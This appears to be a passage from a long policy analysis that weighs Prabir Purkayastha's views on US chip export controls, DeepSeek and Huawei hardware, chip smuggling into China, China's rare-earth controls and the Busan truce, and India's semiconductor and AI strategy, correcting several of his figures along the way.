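Huawei's system is faster in total, as Purkayastha would predict, but uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. A data centre would need 120 Nvidia chips and about 242 kW to reach 300 petaflops. The Huawei system draws 317 kW more, or some 2.8 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $220,000 a year, a modest sum for a system that costs millions. He is therefore right about electricity, and China would hardly need its cheap power to afford the difference. The US may find it harder to supply enough power at all. In *AI Bubble*, a column in the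 same weekly, Sinha (2025) wrote that many American regions already faced grid shortages.

The number of chips is a bigger problem, because China needs 384 where an American company needs 120. Kumar and Sahu write in *From Chips to LLMs* that the ratio has hardly changed with Huawei's newer Ascend 950, since a Blackwell has roughly three times its processing power. They add that only about a fifth of the chips from SMIC's 5 nm process work. Some of Huawei's earlier supply was not Chinese-made. RAND notes that TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in breach of the controls.

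Using more chips also means losing more time to communication between them. Kumar and Sahu write that the chips in a large cluster can spend up to half their time on communication, and that the links in Chinese clusters have less bandwidth than Nvidia's. Doubling the number of chips therefore less than doubles the useful computing.

DeepSeek's algorithms help China less than Purkayastha supposes, because American laboratories can use them too, on faster chips. DeepSeek published its methods, a decision he praised. The algorithms let China do more, but they don't close the gap in computing power. That may be enough if China only wants good models for its own factories and offices, but not if the size of the American lead is what matters, as American officials believe.

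### Did the controls fail, or did they come too late?

The last lesson Purkayastha drew from DeepSeek was "that technology sanctions don't work". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, suggesting that the controls may have sped China up, because engineers who are short of computing power learn to use it well. V3 supports this to some extent, since its designers put much of their effort into coping with the slow links that the US rules had imposed on them. RAND objected that if scarcity helped so much, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not seem to think scarcity helped, and named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his company's main constraint.

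RAND and Allen both think DeepSeek benefited from gaps in the export controls. In October 2022, American officials restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and link speed. They expected this to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the rules. They did not know that Nvidia could slow the links of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, according to Allen's sources, but did not ban either chip until October 2023.

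RAND argues that if Washington had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about 380 days instead of 57. But SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have 30,000 H20s, which would equal nearly 4,500 H800s in raw computing, more than twice the cluster that trained V3. If the estimate is right and DeepSeek had the chips in time, it could have trained the model anyway, though with less computing left over for experiments. To prevent that, Washington would also have had to ban the H20 before DeepSeek could buy so many.

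Allen and Purkayastha disagree less about the long run than they seem to. Allen's report concludes that controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them", and Purkayastha would agree. But Allen thinks the delay is worth having, whereas Purkayastha thinks a control that only delays China has failed.

### Chinese laboratories in 2026

DeepSeek's V4 is the best evidence so far that China can do without Nvidia. Before launch, the company worked with Huawei to make the model run on its Ascend chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it by launch day. Kumar and Sahu call this a transition "to a fully domestic Chinese stack". That seems premature, because running a model is easier than training one, and they report that several sources say DeepSeek trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. They also cite a Stanford estimate that the performance gap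 between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent by March 2026. In their view, the controls widened the gap in chips while the gap in models shrank.

It is doubtful, though, that Chinese laboratories closed the gap with weaker chips. The New York Times matched serial numbers in loan filings with server makers' records and found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwells, which the US does not license for China. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is only about 3,200 chips. But AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that a Reuters review identified over $3 billion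 of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors.

Estimates of the total are much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2 kW per chip, as in the Nvidia system above, that would be about 750,000 chips. Part of the evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships each server, while China records where each server was made, so the difference consists of servers that reached China through somewhere else. Some of these are ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China, but the average price on some routes is so high that many must contain AI chips.

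Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered China under the licences that Washington now grants, partly because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying them.

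If as many chips get through as these figures suggest, Purkayastha is right that the controls have worked badly. But then the success of Chinese models is weak evidence for his claim that China can manage without such chips.

Washington's new restrictions on renting chips abroad have just begun to provide a better test of whether China can manage with weaker chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it into 2027. Another cause of delay is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers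 of a more capable one. To the extent that Chinese laboratories relied on distillation, their low costs came from American models as well as from clever engineering.

AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Purkayastha has made a similar argument since 2021. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Z.ai still plans to finish the larger model, so it does not seem to regard good design as a substitute for chips.

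## China's rare-earth controls and the lesson for India

China has also begun to withhold things that other countries need. In April 2025 it started requiring export licences for seven of the rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements, and in October it announced much wider controls. Purkayastha wrote three columns on the subject that year, in August, October and November. He thought China was using America's own methods and that India would have to find a path between the two countries.

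### Why processing matters more than ore

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but thinly spread and often mixed with radioactive elements such as thorium. Purkayastha explained in The AIDEM in August that this makes mining them easier than processing them. A plant must concentrate the ore and then separate elements that are chemically almost alike. It usually mixes a solution of them with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next, and may have to repeat this step hundreds of times. Other factories turn the purified oxides into metal and the metal into magnets. By his figures, China mines about 60 percent of the world's rare earths but processes nearly 90 percent. For the "heavy" ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, he put its share of processing above 99 percent.

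Purkayastha somewhat understated what America's allies can do. He wrote that the Australian company Lynas sends its material to China for final processing, but Lynas has long separated most of its output in Malaysia, and in May 2025 it produced dysprosium there too. He also wrote that no US ally can make magnets with heavy rare earths, but Japanese companies do, though largely from Chinese dysprosium.

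These metals matter mainly because they are used in magnets. In August Purkayastha mistakenly called the magnets "electromagnets". An electromagnet is a coil that is magnetic only while a current flows through it, and it needs no rare earths. He meant permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, and by November he was using the right term. A permanent magnet needs no current, so a motor built around one can be smaller and waste less energy. Dysprosium and terbium keep the magnet from losing its magnetism in the heat of a car motor or a missile. China's licences cover those two elements but not neodymium.

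His percentages for the world's reserves also add up to 120.6: China 44, Vietnam 22, Brazil and Russia 21 each, India 6.9 and Australia 5.7. The US Geological Survey has published these same numbers as millions of tonnes. China's 44 million tonnes were about a third of the world total in the survey's 2023 edition. The survey has since cut its estimates for Vietnam and Russia sharply, which raises China's share to nearly half and puts India third, after Brazil. These corrections don't affect his argument, since he says that China has no monopoly on the ore.

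Purkayastha asks how China came to dominate an industry that the US led from the 1950s to the 1980s, but he does not fully answer the question. The usual explanation is that Chinese producers were cheaper, partly because they spent less on dealing with toxic waste, and the main American mine stopped digging in 2002. If so, China's lead may be easier to break than ASML's, because a competitor needs money and patience more than a new invention. Japan has tried to reduce its dependence on China since 2010, when China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands. It paid for new sources, including Lynas, and cut China's share of its supply from almost 90 percent to about 60 percent in roughly a decade. Purkayastha expects both China's rare-earth monopoly and America's chip monopoly to end.

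### Announcement No. 61 and the charge of hypocrisy

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce published Announcement No. 61, which extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. A Japanese company selling a magnet to a German carmaker, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese material, such as dysprosium, made up at least 0.1 percent of the magnet's value. It would also have needed one if it had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making, wherever the metal came from.

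Purkayastha quoted Gracelin Baskaran of CSIS, who wrote that China was applying the foreign direct product rule for the first time and that Washington had introduced the rule in 1959. The part of China's controls that covers Chinese technology closely copies that rule. The part that covers Chinese content looks more like another American rule, which applies to foreign goods when controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, usually 25 percent. China's threshold of 0.1 percent was far stricter.

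President Trump called the Chinese measures a "war on the whole world". Purkayastha replied that China "appears to have only copied the US", which had been waging such a war for a long time. He stressed that the US had acted first, issuing its affiliates rule on 29 September, which by his count raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from 1,300 to more than 20,000. He is right that Washington began the practice, but he declined to discuss whether the two sets of controls were equivalent. That question matters to other countries, because their companies that need Beijing's permission are no better off when others need Washington's.

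In the same announcement, China said it would review case by case any application for rare earths used to make processors at 14 nm or finer. Purkayastha pointed out in November that ASML's machines need rare earths for their lasers and magnets, so the strongest American lever, restricting sales of those machines, depends in part on rare earths, China's strongest lever.

His best-known example of American overreach is less reliable. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the US government's request. Purkayastha writes that the case concerned sales of Huawei equipment to Iran in breach of US export controls, and that no American technology was involved. But the US charged Meng with bank and wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that she had misled HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, causing the bank to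 clear payments that broke American sanctions. American goods were also involved, since Skycom had offered Hewlett-Packard computers to an Iranian phone company.

The distinction mattered in court because Canada extradites people only for acts that are also crimes in Canada, which fraud is and breaking American sanctions was not. Still, the US claimed jurisdiction over what Meng had told a British bank in Hong Kong because the dollars passed through American banks. That is a broad claim, and Purkayastha could have made his point with the real charges. Meng returned to China in September 2021 under a deal with the prosecutors, who later dropped the case.

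### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump lowered tariffs, and China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to buy American soybeans again and to pause its new rare-earth controls, according to Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. Trump also dropped a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, due to start on 1 November. (Purkayastha had written in October as if it were already in force.)

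On the day of the meeting, before he had seen the terms, Purkayastha (2025) wrote in *Trump's Trade War* that the immediate crisis might be over but the larger trade war would go on unless the US returned to common trade rules. He thought a return unlikely because Trump and Biden had both undermined the WTO by leaving its appeals body without judges. Peoples Dispatch ran the column two days after its first publication, as *Trump's trade war* (Purkayastha, 2025), with the same argument but a headline softened from "war will continue" to "road to peace still uncertain".

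So far he has been right. The truce has survived on short extensions, and China has kept or added several controls:

| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
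| Licences for five more rare earths, and the rules for foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Draft |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) give the dates for the rare earths, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) gives those for gallium and the other metals. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In the same article, a former Chinese diplomat said that Beijing has learned to keep its promises one step at a time, so that it has something left to withhold if Washington turns tougher. Washington did turn tougher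 on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when its new chip rule took effect. Purkayastha argued that peace depended on a change in American policy, but China chose to keep its April licences throughout the truce, so peace would now require changes on both sides.

The draft on AI technologies would extend China's use of what Purkayastha calls technology denial. It covers models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft would restrict deploying listed models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. DeepSeek's published models would therefore remain available, but its later models might lack the openness that Purkayastha praised.

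He had another reason to doubt that the two economies could be separated. He wrote in November that the engine of a Model T Ford had about 100 moving parts, while a modern petrol car's engine has 1,000 to 2,000, and chip-based electronics account for 40 to 50 percent of the car's cost. Because so many parts come from so many places, he thought it "near impossible" to divide the world into self-sufficient blocs. The argument is good, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same column that the world is returning to the separate economies of the Cold War. Needing so many parts from so many places also limits what any one country, including India, can hope to make for itself.

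### What technology denial did to India

India is Purkayastha's main evidence that denying countries technology fails. He recalls bans on equipment for its nuclear and space industries, on supercomputers and on precision machine tools. Even fertiliser plants came under the controls, because some of their technology can also produce heavy water, which certain nuclear reactors need. In October 2025 he attributed most of these restrictions to COCOM, but COCOM mainly targeted the socialist countries. The restrictions on India came largely from two other groups, which he had named in Globetrotter in 2022: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which supplier states set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987.

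Purkayastha wrote in his DeepSeek column that sanctions "did not work against India in the nuclear and space sectors". The cryogenic rocket engine is a fair test of that claim. It burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other fuels and makes it easier to lift heavy satellites into high orbits. In 1991 India agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. The US objected that this would spread missile technology, although an engine whose fuel must stay below minus 250 degrees Celsius is a poor choice for a missile. In May 1992 the US imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency. In 1993 Russia cancelled the technology transfer and kept only the sale of finished engines.

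India began its own engine project in 1994. It launched a rocket with a Russian cryogenic stage in 2001, tried its own in April 2010 and failed, and succeeded in January 2014. The American sanctions did not stop India from building the engine, but it took 20 years. If India would have needed until 2000 to master the engine with Russian help, the sanctions delayed it by about 14 years, though some of that delay had other causes, such as the arrest of the project's head in 1994 on a false charge of spying.

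A delay like that would be very long in chipmaking, where a new node arrives every two or three years. China can spend far more on lithography than India could on rockets, but India could buy finished engines while it developed its own, and nobody will sell China an EUV machine. The case supports Purkayastha's claim that denial does not work forever, though it would also encourage an American official who hopes to hold China back for a decade.

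### The Mohali fire and the advice not to build

India's weakness in chips has little to do with sanctions. A state-owned factory, Semiconductor Complex Ltd, started production at Mohali in northern India in 1984. Taiwan and South Korea were then nowhere near their present strength, according to The Tribune's *When India's dream of becoming semiconductor powerhouse was shattered*. A fire destroyed the factory in 1989. An inquiry ruled out outside sabotage and blamed management for failing to control the fire. Purkayastha wrote in NewsClick in 2021 that India "missed the semiconductor bus" when its policymakers, preferring to rely on software, decided not to rebuild.

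The government did rebuild the plant on a small scale, and production resumed in the late 1990s. The Mohali plant now makes chips at 180 nm, a node that the leading companies reached around 1999, and the India Semiconductor Mission announced in November 2025 that the government would spend 45 billion rupees to modernise it. So Purkayastha has the detail wrong, but India did choose to drop out of the race.

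Purkayastha feared that India would make the same choice in AI. He recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had dismissed as "totally hopeless" any attempt by a small team to match the big American companies' basic models, and he thought DeepSeek had proved Altman wrong. Altman made the remark in Delhi in June 2023, when an investor asked whether three Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training such models, but that it was their job to try anyway. In Delhi again in February 2025, he said people had taken the remark out of context and that India should be among the leaders in AI. DeepSeek is weak evidence that a team with $10 million could succeed, since its chips were worth far more than that.

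Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the Indian software company Infosys, advised India to use basic models rather than build them. Purkayastha took this as "ceding the tech baton completely to the US". That is a little unfair to Nilekani, who wanted India to collect data in its own languages and train small models on it. But India has since gone further than he advised. In March 2026 Sarvam AI released a 105-billion-parameter model, the first Indian model of that size trained from scratch, according to Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026). Sarvam trained it on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages and published its weights. The model is much smaller than DeepSeek's models and does not match the best ones, but it suggests Purkayastha was right to think India could build its own.

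### "Fake self-reliance" and the new chip plants

In 2022 Purkayastha warned India against the "fake self-reliance" of supporting local manufacturing without developing the knowledge behind it. *Neo-Colonialism and the New Tech Wars* (Paul, 2025) reports a talk in Kerala in which he expanded on this. He said India had given up on self-reliance in the 1990s because it believed technology "can be bought from the market". He wanted India to have a few technologies of its own that it could exchange for others, rather than make everything itself. The state must lead this effort, he thought, because capitalists only buy the technology they need.

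Rare earths fit this diagnosis well. India has a lot of ore, but its state company, IREL, treated the metals mainly as a by-product of extracting thorium for nuclear power. In November 2025 the government approved 72.8 billion rupees for factories meant to make 6,000 tonnes of permanent magnets a year.

The chip programme is larger, and India approved 760 billion rupees for it in 2021. Tata Electronics is building the country's first big commercial chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC. The plant is to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month at 28 nm, a node that TSMC introduced in 2011. Tata also signed an agreement with ASML this year. Bhandari (2026), in *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing*, explains that it is a memorandum of understanding on deep ultraviolet machines, which suffice for 28 nm. ASML has reason to want a new market, since its sales to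 China may fall further.

By Purkayastha's standard, a plant with Taiwanese methods and Dutch machines might count as fake self-reliance. But TSMC started in 1987 with technology from the Dutch company Philips, and its engineers learned by running the plant. The important question is whether Indian engineers will be able to improve the process after they have learned it. The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore, takes a similar view in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last* (2026). It argues that such knowledge "ultimately lives in people" and welcomes the money for training in the second phase of the programme.

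In chip design, India has the opposite problem. It has plenty of the knowledge that Purkayastha values, but few companies that can use it for themselves. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, and nearly all of the 25 largest design companies have offices there, but foreign firms own almost all of the designs produced. When India launched its subsidy for chip design, the government estimated that the country's own design companies had a combined revenue of less than 1.5 billion rupees (under $20 million) a year.

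He suggested that India could develop something to trade in renewable energy, from pure silicon to solar panels and batteries. India would then be competing with China in China's strongest field. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, agrees that India must build more, and complains that its AI programme bought all 38,000 of its GPUs. Bhandari suggests advanced packaging, which stacks chips and memory closely together. The connecting layers need only a 65 nm process, and US export controls mostly don't restrict this work. This seems more promising for India, although the country would still need a steadier power supply. *Semiconductor Chips Will Come, But Only After India Has Enough Electricity*, a guest article in NewsClick, notes that a modern chip factory needs 100 to 150 megawatts around the clock, and that a brief dip in voltage can ruin whole batches.

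### A middle path, or closer to Washington?

Purkayastha expects global trade to split into blocs and wants India to find a "viable middle path" like the one it followed in the Cold War. He does not explain what this would mean for chips, and his own examples show that non-alignment did not protect India from being denied technology during that period. He says less about other developing countries, but in the Kerala talk he described today's trade wars as a return of colonial methods meant to hold them back, and recommended China's control of whole supply chains as a useful example.

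In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to chips. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) argued that India needs reliable access to raw materials and to American AI technology to bring AI into its wider economy. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), Bhandari welcomed the step but noted that the details were still missing.

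Constantino Xavier, of the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi, argues in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* that India cannot shape the rules for new technology alone and should work more closely with the US and other democracies against China's state-led model. He thinks India is less effective when it tries to align with all sides. Purkayastha would object that Washington makes the rules and its partners have to accept them. Xavier partly concedes this, since he doubts that Trump shares his aims and expects the US to treat India mainly as a market.

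Recent experience gives India reason to be cautious about relying on American chips and AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India to about 50,000 advanced GPUs over three years, and Trump cancelled it four months later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about forty organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, none of them Indian. The US government later ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to another model, Fable 5. But India cannot make such chips or models for now, and China is hardly a safer supplier. India's government keeps Huawei out of the country's 5G networks, and Xavier notes that China's rare-earth restrictions have hurt India too.

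The Takshashila Institution proposes something close to a middle path for AI, in more detail than Purkayastha does. It says India should get its chips through Pax Silica, avoid Chinese hardware and go on using Chinese open-weight models, which run on any suitable machine. For defence, it says India should control the whole system, because a hidden fault in a foreign model can survive retraining. It also wants India to pay for software that lets programs switch between different makers' chips, to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. The institution doubts that India could copy China's use of many weaker chips, because India lacks the electricity.

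India's government seems to be moving in roughly this direction, though with some concessions to Washington's approach. In September 2025 it tightened its export controls on lithography machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. Bhandari sees this as preparation for buying such machines, since the Dutch will want assurances that India won't pass them on.
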